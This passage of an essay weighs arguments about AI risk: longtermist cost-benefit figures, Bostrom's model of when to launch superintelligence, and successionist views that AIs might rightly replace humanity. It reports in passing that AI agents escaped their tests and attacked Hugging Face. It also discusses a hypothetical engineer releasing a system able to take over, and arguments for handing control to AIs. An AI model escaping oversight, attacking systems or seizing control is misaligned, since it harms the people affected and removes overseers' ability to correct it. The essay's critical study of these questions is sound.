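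They also deny that the probabilities are tiny for society as a whole. By their figures, spending $1 billion would give a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. People wear helmets to guard against smaller risks, such as the roughly one-in-a-million chance of dying while cycling 35 miles. Individuals are in a weaker position, because a $10,000 donor's share of the same effect would be one in ten billion.

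Irving's 50% doesn't answer the objection, because what matters is the chance that your action changes the outcome. A person can face a very large risk and have almost no power over it, so the objection applies to tyranny as much as to extinction.

### Do we know enough to help?

Greaves and MacAskill compare us with a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of encouraging science. We may be missing something just as important.

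They reply that we always act with incomplete knowledge, and that we can leave room in our estimates for possibilities we haven't thought of. They also think it's too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That isn't obvious, because, as a commenter in the Forum discussion pointed out, longtermists themselves disagree about whether speeding up "safe" AI research raises or lowers the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's list of places doing safety research included a lab within OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face five years later. The attack might have been worse without that research, but we have no way to check.

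Another commenter, without defending longtermism itself, argued that Thorstad's doubts about predicting distant effects don't apply to watching for asteroids. But asteroids don't change course because someone is watching them, as a critic in the discussion noted, and AI systems might change their behavior. The asteroid example shows that we aren't always clueless about the far future, but it doesn't show that we know how to make AI safe.

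We are uncertain about the long-term effects of both kinds of catastrophe, though probably not equally. We can be confident that extinction would be permanent, but we would have to predict politics over thousands of years to know that a tyranny would last. 80,000 Hours is generally less confident in efforts to steer the future in a better direction than in efforts to prevent extinction. But preventing extinction is good for people not yet born only if their lives would be worth living, which is also a guess.

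### What if the danger never goes away?

Thorstad objects that the restricted estimate, which assumes humanity will last another million years, conflicts with the pessimists' own view of the risk. If every century were about as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, humanity would be very unlikely to last even another two thousand years.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) sets the risk of extinction at 20% in every century and treats all centuries as equally valuable. We then have an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next as well, and so on. These chances add up to four expected centuries. If we removed this century's risk completely, we would be sure to survive it and could expect four more centuries after it, so the total would rise by only one century, to five.

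If each century has value *v* and carries risk *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* of its current level adds *fv*, which is at most the value of one century.

In the earlier calculation, surviving this century is now worth five centuries of 10 billion lives each, or 50 billion lives, so a one-in-a-million cut in the risk saves 50,000 people instead of 100 million. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion buys a cut ten times as large and saves 500,000 people, at $2,000 each instead of $1. That is still twice as many people per dollar as mosquito nets save, but the margin is far smaller than before. If the money achieved a third of what they suppose, nets would save more people for the same amount.

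Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a similar point about a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing engineered and natural plagues. One of the proposal's models put the cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% risk per century of extinction from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because preventing a plague achieves much less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards.

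The natural reply is that the danger will pass. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, should do almost anything to get through it. If she faced the same odds every day for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might do better to enjoy the time she had. Thorstad's figures follow the same pattern. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life if the 20% risk per century lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, but only a tenth of one century if it lasts fifty.

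Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a quick fall in risk inconclusive. People may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how they would become wise enough. Settlements on Mars would help against asteroids but probably not against a hostile superintelligence. However, he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. This is an important gap for AI, because many safety advocates think the next few decades will decide whether humanity escapes the danger. But a single authority that nobody can remove is close to what Greaves and MacAskill fear.

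Defenders can also reply that they don't need to be sure the danger will pass. If there is a 1% chance that humanity gets through this period and then lasts a million years, cutting the risk by one in a million is still worth a million lives. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) estimates that such considerations make reducing the risk about 100 times less valuable, but that the value remains vast. However, he assumes a 0.01% chance of a future with 10^52 happy people, which brings back the worry about fanaticism. The version with a 1% chance of a million years on Earth is more modest and more convincing.

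Thorstad's models cover only extinction, but persistent risk would also shorten a tyranny. With a 20% risk of extinction each century, even a regime that nobody could overthrow would last about four centuries on average, making it far less important than one that lasted a million years. But a government that could stop every rebellion might also be able to stop every war and plague, in which case the tyranny would last much longer.

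## Does the case for safe AI depend on people not yet born?

The case for safe AI doesn't depend on people not yet born. The hardest objections to the last argument concern people who don't exist yet, so they don't affect a woman of 35 who would like to see 2050. If AI could kill her, her parents and her friends, they all have a reason to want companies to build it safely.

People not yet born matter more to how long we should be willing to wait for superintelligence than to whether it should be built safely. Everyone alive today will eventually die if nobody builds superintelligence, and a superintelligence might postpone their deaths by centuries. Someone who counts only people alive now may therefore want it sooner than someone who also counts future generations.

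### "You and everyone you know"

Many safety advocates used to introduce AI risk through longtermism. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Scott Alexander thought this was a poor way to reach most people. He proposed telling anyone under about 50 that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". Listeners can find that alarming without having a view about the distant future, so the conversation can move directly to whether it is true.

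Alexander also thinks that longtermists rarely disagree in practice with thoughtful people who plan only for the next hundred years. To find a case where they would, he imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is equivalent to saving 100 million lives, counting only people alive at the time. A longtermist would try to prevent the war, because it would also keep every later generation from being born. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, and Alexander admits he assumed this to make the math work.

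The philosopher William MacAskill commented on Alexander's post that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he worried about telling people that AI could kill them without also persuading them to care about later generations. Some of those people would notice how good aligned AI could be for people alive now, decide that the risk was small in comparison, and try to speed up AI.

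### What should a government pay?

Alexander's point gives one woman a reason to worry, but a government also has to decide how much to spend. To work that out, Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses the same cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. It starts from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%.

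They turn this into a risk for each American:

1. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, because ten decades at that rate add up to 17%.
2. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each person's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. Multiplying 1.85% by 5/9 gives about 1.03%.
3. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the average down to about 1%.

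That is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same decade. AI accounts for more than half of the total, since applying the same steps to Ord's 10% for AI alone gives about 0.6%.

Economists put a price on reducing the risk by looking at what people pay for small improvements in their own safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

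Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They think it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit comes later than the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is more than the package's expected cost even without counting the benefits to anyone else.

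The weakest number in this calculation is the 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to picture a huge number of worlds that might be ours, given what we know. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, but nobody can check this. If the true figure were half as large, the package would fail the cost-benefit test on these cautious assumptions. Their best guess is 0.5 points. With that figure, the ordinary $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

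The case for the AI spending is less fragile. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious values, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Even if the superforecasters are right that AI has only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction this century, and the risk is spread evenly over the century, the spending would need to remove only about 3% of the decade's share of that risk. We don't know whether research can do this, but the required reduction is small.

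Shulman and Thornley explain why governments might not have taken this bargain already, even if it is a good one. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but almost no one would benefit enough personally to make working for it worthwhile. A campaigner gives up years of her life and receives one share in 330 million of the benefit to Americans. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists are well placed to do this work because they are willing to make sacrifices for other people.

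### Does the longtermist argument ask for too much?

Shulman and Thornley also think governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because it "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for later generations never to exist, then even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify almost any sacrifice by living people.

On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, cutting extinction risk by one in a million saves 100 million lives. A government that valued each life at $7 million should be willing to pay $700 trillion for that cut, several times what the world produces in a year.

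Shulman and Thornley write that such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that posed only very small risks. It might also build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently apart from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would remove it, and Shulman and Thornley think there are clear moral objections to forcing such a policy on them.

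Ord rejected the charge in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of us think that people matter equally wherever they were born, but we don't conclude that a government may take nearly everything its citizens own and send it abroad. We can limit what living people must give up for later generations in the same way. Ord also thinks extinction would be especially bad for reasons that don't depend on how many people might live in the future, such as that it would break a chain of 10,000 generations. His long-term target for spending on these risks is about 1% of world output. That is a larger share than Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost around 0.2% of US output a year, but it is hardly an extreme sacrifice.

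One of the two replied that a government can't use these gentler arguments to decide where to stop spending. It can use cost-benefit analysis, which sets how much risk each billion dollars has to remove. Ord is right that longtermists can accept limits on sacrifice. But once they do, those limits determine the size of the budget, and the trillions of future lives hardly affect it.

The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because the best measures for protecting later generations also save living people cheaply, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and cut the total to 0.5%. Wastewater monitoring would then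 halve the second chance, but this would remove only another 0.25 percentage points. A government that had already paid for every measure that passes the cost-benefit test would gain little by going further.

The main exception is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save very few people alive today, so the case for it depends on people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to pay for such a refuge. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

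This cost-benefit argument supports research, monitoring and better safeguards, none of which delays useful technology for long. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures for diseases. They don't need to estimate that loss because the measures they propose don't cause it, though a long pause in AI development might.

### Should people alive now want superintelligence sooner?

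*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models MacAskill's worry mathematically. Bostrom had defended enormous delays for the sake of a safer future in "Astronomical Waste", but here he adopts the person-affecting view.

Bengio and several other writers have compared the AI race to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine, everyone alive now will eventually die too. If superintelligence could cure ageing, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths.

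Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. Someone who never aged and faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people more years on average than never launching if

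(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* has to be below about 97%.

Bostrom's test compares launching now only with never launching, and he models the options in between separately. The test also measures only how long people live on average. He doesn't conclude that anyone should launch a system with a 96% chance of killing us, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the interests of people not yet born for later work.

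The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence did not affect ageing and gave the average person only 20 more years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Someone who doubts that AI will cure ageing can therefore accept Bostrom's method and still reject most of the risk he seems to allow.

An average also doesn't show how the years are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years would pass, because the average would be 56 years per person (4% of 1,400). It would be strange to call that a good result for people alive today.

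### The child and the 80-year-old

Forty years is an average over everyone alive. Bostrom doesn't apply the test to particular ages, but anyone can do so by replacing the 40 with a person's remaining years. A child with 75 years left should accept a risk of up to 1 − 75/1,400, or about 94.6%, and an 80-year-old with nine years left up to 1 − 9/1,400, or about 99.4%.

Those limits on risk look close together because the possible gain in lifespan is so large. The child needs at least a 5.4% chance that the launch goes well, and the 80-year-old needs at least 0.6%. If superintelligence added 20 years to each life, the limit would be 21% for the child and 69% for the 80-year-old.

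The two differ much more over when to launch. Waiting a year gives safety researchers more time to make the launch less dangerous, but the two may die before it happens. So it makes sense for them to wait roughly as long as the yearly increase in the chance of success, relative to its current level, exceeds their yearly chance of dying.

The appendix to Bostrom's paper confirms this rule with a small correction. Let *S* be the chance that a launch would succeed and *S′* the rate at which it is rising. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful one. Waiting adds to the years a person can expect while

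*S′*/*S* > *m*₀ − *m*₁/*S*.

The last term makes waiting slightly more attractive, because a year spent waiting is also a year of life. The term is small enough to ignore in a rough calculation.

Suppose the risk today is 50%, Irving's figure, and safety research cuts it by a tenth every year. After one year the risk is 45%, and the chance of success has risen from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%. The average person in Bostrom's model has only a 2.5% chance of dying that year, so they should wait. The gains shrink as the risk falls, and after about nine years they no longer make up for the deaths. The risk is then about 19%, and the average person should want the launch to go ahead.

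The 80-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is about 11%, should want to launch at once. The child, whose yearly chance of dying is about 1.3% in this model, should wait nearly 15 years, until the risk is below 11%.

| Person | Years left | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | The same, if AI adds only 20 years | Best delay if a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 75 | 94.6% | 21% | About 15 years |
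| Average person | 40 | 97.1% | 33% | About 9 years |
| 80-year-old | 9 | 99.4% | 69% | None |

The model probably understates how long the child should wait. It assumes that each person's chance of dying stays the same every year, but a child is very unlikely to die for decades and loses little by waiting that long.

When a person should want to launch depends on how many years they have left, not on their age. The sick girl in Bengio's car, who has ten years to live, should want to launch after about four months. On Bostrom's figures, her interests are almost the same as the 80-year-old's and very different from her classmate's.

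### Does a longer wait make AI safer?

The example above gives the average person a reason to want a nine-year delay even if she gives no thought to later generations, so Bostrom's paper isn't simply an argument for the present race. The result depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk. With a 50% risk, she should wait only if each further year reduces it by more than about 2.3% of its current level. If safety research is slower than that, she should launch immediately, since she will be older next year and the machine will be hardly any safer. If research is extremely fast, she doesn't need to wait long either. She should wait longest when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly but steadily.

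Nobody has measured this rate, and it may change over time. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing before its full release, usually for months or a few years.

That plan depends on a company pausing when its product is most valuable. Bostrom says the leading developer could use up its lead working on safety, but he thinks that lead is only a few months. The attack on Hugging Face is another reason for doubt, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models. A system that can escape from its tests might do serious harm during the pause Bostrom recommends.

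Bostrom tries several changes to the model. Giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less. Assuming that extra years matter less the more of them you have usually lengthens it too. Few people, for example, would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, even though their expected years of life would be the same. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the best date moves earlier.

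Better medicine would make more difference. If we were confident that ordinary research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for superintelligence at less risk to themselves than a ten-year wait carries now. One commenter on the paper complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because his argument for speed relies on superintelligence being the main way to save people alive today.

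### Whose interests should decide?

No single launch date suits both the child and the 80-year-old. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He thinks the best date for society moves earlier if we give extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories do.

Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that the child should come first because the 80-year-old has already had a full life. He concedes that accepting it would make the best delay significantly longer. But he thinks people tire of life in old age mainly when they are ill, lonely or in pain, and superintelligence might cure much of that. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

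This shows that old people value their lives, but not that it is fair to risk a child's ordinary lifespan to extend theirs. If a lifeboat had one place left, many of us would give it to a ten-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, without thinking that the 80-year-old's next year was worthless.

Many old people would agree, because they love their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, so the two kinds of concern might roughly cancel out. I doubt that they do. Plenty of mothers would die for their sons but would be horrified if their sons took a serious risk of death to give them another ten years. Bostrom doesn't measure how strong each kind of concern is, and the difference could change the date a good deal.

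The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes a step this large. He also suspects that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

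Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the comments on his paper. He wrote that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, but someone else can still help by working out the odds. He added that whatever process settles the matter for AI probably won't be the most legitimate one.

Working out the odds is useful, but the comparison with surgery fails because a heart patient risks only his own life. An 80-year-old who votes to launch now also risks the life of the child, who would rather wait 15 years for a safer launch. Häggström's majority vote wouldn't fully solve this, since children can't vote.

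### How much do later generations change the answer?

Häggström is angriest about the way Bostrom presents his conclusions. He accuses Bostrom of arguing boldly for speed while leaving himself room to tell critics he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom told other critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and he admitted that people would probably quote the paper carelessly. Häggström has a point, because although the paper states its limits clearly near the beginning, Bostrom says in the conclusion, without qualification, that surgery is the right comparison.

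Häggström also notes that in some of Bostrom's cases, launching immediately comes out as the best choice even at a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if waiting is almost useless, with safety research cutting the risk by less than 0.06% of its level each year. Even then, launching means accepting near-certain death for everyone in exchange for a small chance of very long lives. Critics of Greaves and MacAskill called this kind of reasoning fanatical when the possible gain was a vast future population, and it is no easier to accept for the sake of 1,400 years of life for ourselves.

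Bostrom's models also leave out futures that are worse than death, such as a permanent dictatorship that keeps people alive in misery for centuries, because they give life after a successful launch a positive value. Someone who counts only people alive today should still fear such a future, perhaps more than a quick death, and including it would favour a longer wait before launch.

Bostrom's basic calculations also leave out living people's desire for humanity to continue after them. A 70-year-old couple may hope for great-grandchildren they will never meet. A person-affecting view can take that hope into account because it belongs to people who exist, even if the view gives no weight to the great-grandchildren themselves. He acknowledges such preferences but says they need a separate analysis.

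One commenter on the paper asked what would happen if living people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the average person wanted to launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19%. Giving up a tenth of their life expectancy would allow a delay of nearly 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%. On the impersonal view of "Astronomical Waste", people should keep waiting long after everyone now alive has died, provided the risk is still falling and nothing else is likely to kill everyone first.

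## Could artificial minds count as later generations?

People who argue for a very long wait for the sake of later generations usually picture those generations as human. Some writers think this is a mistake.

Suppose the last human dies in 2150, but AI systems keep the mines and power stations running, build more machines and eventually spread to other stars. They might have experiences, most of them good, or they might talk and plan much as we do but feel nothing. Whether such successors would make up for our absence depends on why we cared about later generations.

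### Robin Hanson's "mind children"

The economist Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, says people fear advanced AIs as they would an alien invasion. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he replies that human-level AIs won't be aliens, because they are "literally our descendants".

Hanson uses "genes" broadly, to mean whatever in us shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants. For billions of years that was mostly DNA, but he thinks culture has carried most human "genes" for at least the last ten thousand years. We want AIs to live among us, so we are giving them human traits such as laughter, friendship and a love of liberty. They will tend to pass these traits on to the AIs they help build. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very strange ones, so Hanson thinks it would be a "huge evolutionary mistake" to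 fight our AI descendants.

Hanson takes the phrase "mind children" from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made it the title of a 1988 book, and also credits the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. He draws on Moravec's earlier argument that machines would inherit human culture and carry it on without human bodies. Hanson uses the idea to argue against holding AI back, which he compares to banning people from leaving Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber those who stayed behind and kill them. He thinks such a ban would be foolish, since no settlers exist yet and they would be our own descendants, and he says the same of AI. He regards the demand for total alignment as a demand for eternal slavery, and wants AIs to be free to choose what they become.

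Natural selection is a poor guide to what we owe anyone. A man who fathers forty children through a sperm bank leaves more descendants than a man who adopts two, but that doesn't make him a better father. Hanson also assumes that AIs will inherit love and friendship, which safety advocates doubt. Making sure AIs inherit them is a large part of alignment. This needn't be slavery, just as parents can spend years trying to make their children kind and still leave them free to choose their own lives.

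Hanson wasn't asking anyone to accept extinction. In 2023 he thought AIs were nowhere near able or inclined to kill us, partly because developers test and monitor their agents closely. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, which makes such testing and monitoring less reassuring.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, describes people he has met who see AIs as humanity's children and conclude that humanity can give up its life for them. He disagrees, mainly because we can develop AI without sacrificing anyone.

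### Would extinction by AI lose the future?

The researcher Matthew Barnett's argument doesn't depend on AIs being our relatives. He criticises the case for delaying AI usually made by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. That case applies Bostrom's older reasoning to AI: extinction would eliminate nearly all the good the future could hold, and delay makes extinction less likely, so even a long delay is worthwhile.

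Barnett thinks this reasoning works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid could end civilisation, whereas AIs that killed us could then build a civilisation across the galaxy. Utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible and don't mind which species has it, so they need a further reason to think the AIs' civilisation would be worth less than ours, and Barnett rarely sees anyone defend one. He concludes that the usual argument rests on a preference for the human species.

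He accepts that our deaths would be a disaster for us, but living people also lose if medical progress comes late. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people die each year, so if AI could have saved them all, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause, in exchange for cutting the risk by one percentage point. On those assumptions, each year of a pause has to cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk is instead 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year cuts it by 5 points, well above that threshold. This part of the disagreement is about how big the danger is, and people can take either side without being utilitarians.

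Barnett also compares replacement by AIs to the ordinary replacement of each generation by the next. One critic replied that children share far more of our values than AIs would, because we have genes and culture in common with them. Barnett answered that human data will shape AIs too. Neither can prove the point yet, but a simpler difference is that children don't usually kill their parents to take their property. AIs could take the place only of people not yet born. If an eight-year-old girl were killed, neither AIs nor a new baby could compensate her for the 75 years she would have had.

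To show that most people care little about the human species, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans take over. Most people would surely prefer the first. But the example changes both how people live and who replaces them, so it shows only that people care more about a century of happiness than about who comes next. A fairer test would give everyone the same hundred years in both futures and vary only whether aliens or humans take over.

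Barnett grants that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AIs won't be conscious or will suffer terribly, but he wants evidence, and without it he would suspend judgment. But a utilitarian who suspends judgment still has a good reason to wait and find out. Bostrom's older reasoning implies that even a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that the future contains happy minds would be worth a delay of millions of years. A century spent studying consciousness seems more likely to raise that chance than to lower it, though Barnett could correctly reply that nobody has shown that waiting would help.

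### How happy could machines be?

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give several reasons why machines might get far more wellbeing than people from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Software is also easy to copy, and a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do. Its pleasures might be stronger too. Our worst pains probably evolved to be more intense than our best pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose its chance of having any more offspring, whereas no single meal matters that much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

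On these numbers, a utilitarian might favour the machines even while doubting that they feel anything. If there is a 10% chance that they do, and they would have 120 times as much happy life as we do for the same energy, their expected total is 12 times ours. But engineers might also create minds that suffer more than any human can, which would make the machines' future worse than one with no minds in it. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* adds that the case for creating digital minds is strongest for people who think that adding happy lives makes the world better, as the impersonal view implies.

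Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity. They don't recommend handing everything over to digital minds.

### Would people at AI companies risk extinction for this?

In *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks describes two groups who might welcome humanity's replacement by artificial minds. Accelerationists want more intelligence in the universe and think the fittest minds should win. Utilitarians want more wellbeing and give no preference to humans. He considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their view sounds kind and they can promote it openly.

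The bluntest public statements come from the other group. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has said that "we should not resist succession", and Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Hendrycks classes both men as accelerationists, so their statements are weak evidence of what utilitarians think. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that such views appeal to people because AI risk is painful to think about, and less so if our replacement seems heroic or inevitable. That may be true of some people, but neither this motive nor Bengio's love for his grandson shows whose view is right.

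Estimates of how many people in AI would accept human extinction come from personal impressions, not surveys. Hendrycks relies on Critch, who estimated that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because it will be fitter. In his 2024 post, Critch drew on conversations with hundreds of colleagues to put the share of AI developers who would accept extinction for the sake of other goals at more than 1% and maybe as high as 10%. The motives he listed included selfishness, hatred of humanity and love for an AI partner, as well as hopes for a better future. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025) that few people hold such views, but that they have great influence.

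Hendrycks also points to a marriage, a former marriage and a once-shared house that connect senior people at Anthropic with leading figures in effective altruism. These ties are weak evidence that the Anthropic people are utilitarians themselves. His quotation from Shulman and Bostrom is more relevant. They write that total wellbeing would eventually be much greater in a world populated by super-beneficiaries, their name for minds that turn resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency. He says they describe a compromise in which such minds get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%, and he compares our share to a terrarium. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, though, that share would be 10 million stars. The bigger worry is whether anyone could make the machines keep to the compromise.

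Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in charge of everything, and an engineer believes this will deprive trillions of AIs of happiness. She might release a system that can take over, even if it could end up killing everyone. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". His argument makes the scenario less far-fetched, although arguing for a transfer of power is very different from carrying one out in secret.

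Replies in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* mostly defend utilitarians. One commenter says utilitarians can favour human survival because AIs might feel nothing or be miserable. The same commenter complains that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because he dislikes its conclusions, and points out that slave owners would have disliked them too. Another argues that anyone who wants a universe of happy machines still has to solve alignment, because a misaligned system will pursue some arbitrary goal. A third replies that an AI could maximise its own wellbeing and still wipe us out.

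Hendrycks would replace utilitarianism with "Eigenism", which says we should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to us. This would justify a mother putting her son before a stranger. But according to one commenter, it also gives the family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined. It may not exclude AIs from our concern either, because Hanson thinks they will be closely connected to us. Hendrycks also suggests that, once AI can do more of the research itself, the US government might block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. The government should have better evidence than this before it vets engineers for their moral philosophy.

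Critch describes a slower route to extinction that teaching AIs to obey wouldn't prevent, because the AIs may be doing exactly what their owners ask. Mining, freight and manufacturing keep growing because machines need them, while farming and healthcare shrink, and a small but increasingly powerful minority of people doesn't mind. He puts the chance that humanity dies out this way at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that we lose control of an early system.

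### Can we care about both children and machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on chips and share none of our values. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they would feel betrayed if people then enslaved machines that could feel. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they say this concern doesn't conflict with protecting children alive today. They think backing off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future is best for both.

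They argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other happy minds. It would take every star it could reach for its own purposes, so no other civilisation could grow there. Soares tells a story in which an AI that never had feelings burns every child on Earth for fuel, then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

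The story illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction but doesn't support it. Hanson expects AIs to inherit much of what we value, and Barnett sees no clear reason to assume that an AI civilisation would be worse than ours. If either is right, non-human minds might not gain from delay. Delay also doesn't suit all living people equally. If the risk that a launch would kill everyone is 50% and falls slowly, an 80-year-old is better off with an early launch. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a launch now would almost certainly kill her too, but that makes delay better for everyone alive only if the danger is about as great as they believe.

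### After the last human

In the story of the last human, the four positions disagree about what matters as well as about what AIs will be like.

| Position | Is the amount of wellbeing all that matters in a successor? | Would our successors have good lives? | If they feel | If they feel nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | No, he asks whether they descend from us | He expects them to inherit human traits | Our descendants live on | Apparently the same |
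| Barnett | Yes, or the satisfaction of their preferences | Unknown | Terrible for those who died, but the future may lose little | Most of the value is gone, unless unfelt preferences count |
| Hendrycks | No, connection to us matters | Possibly | A catastrophe | A catastrophe |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No, killing us is a tragedy in itself | Probably not | Still a tragedy | A wasteland |

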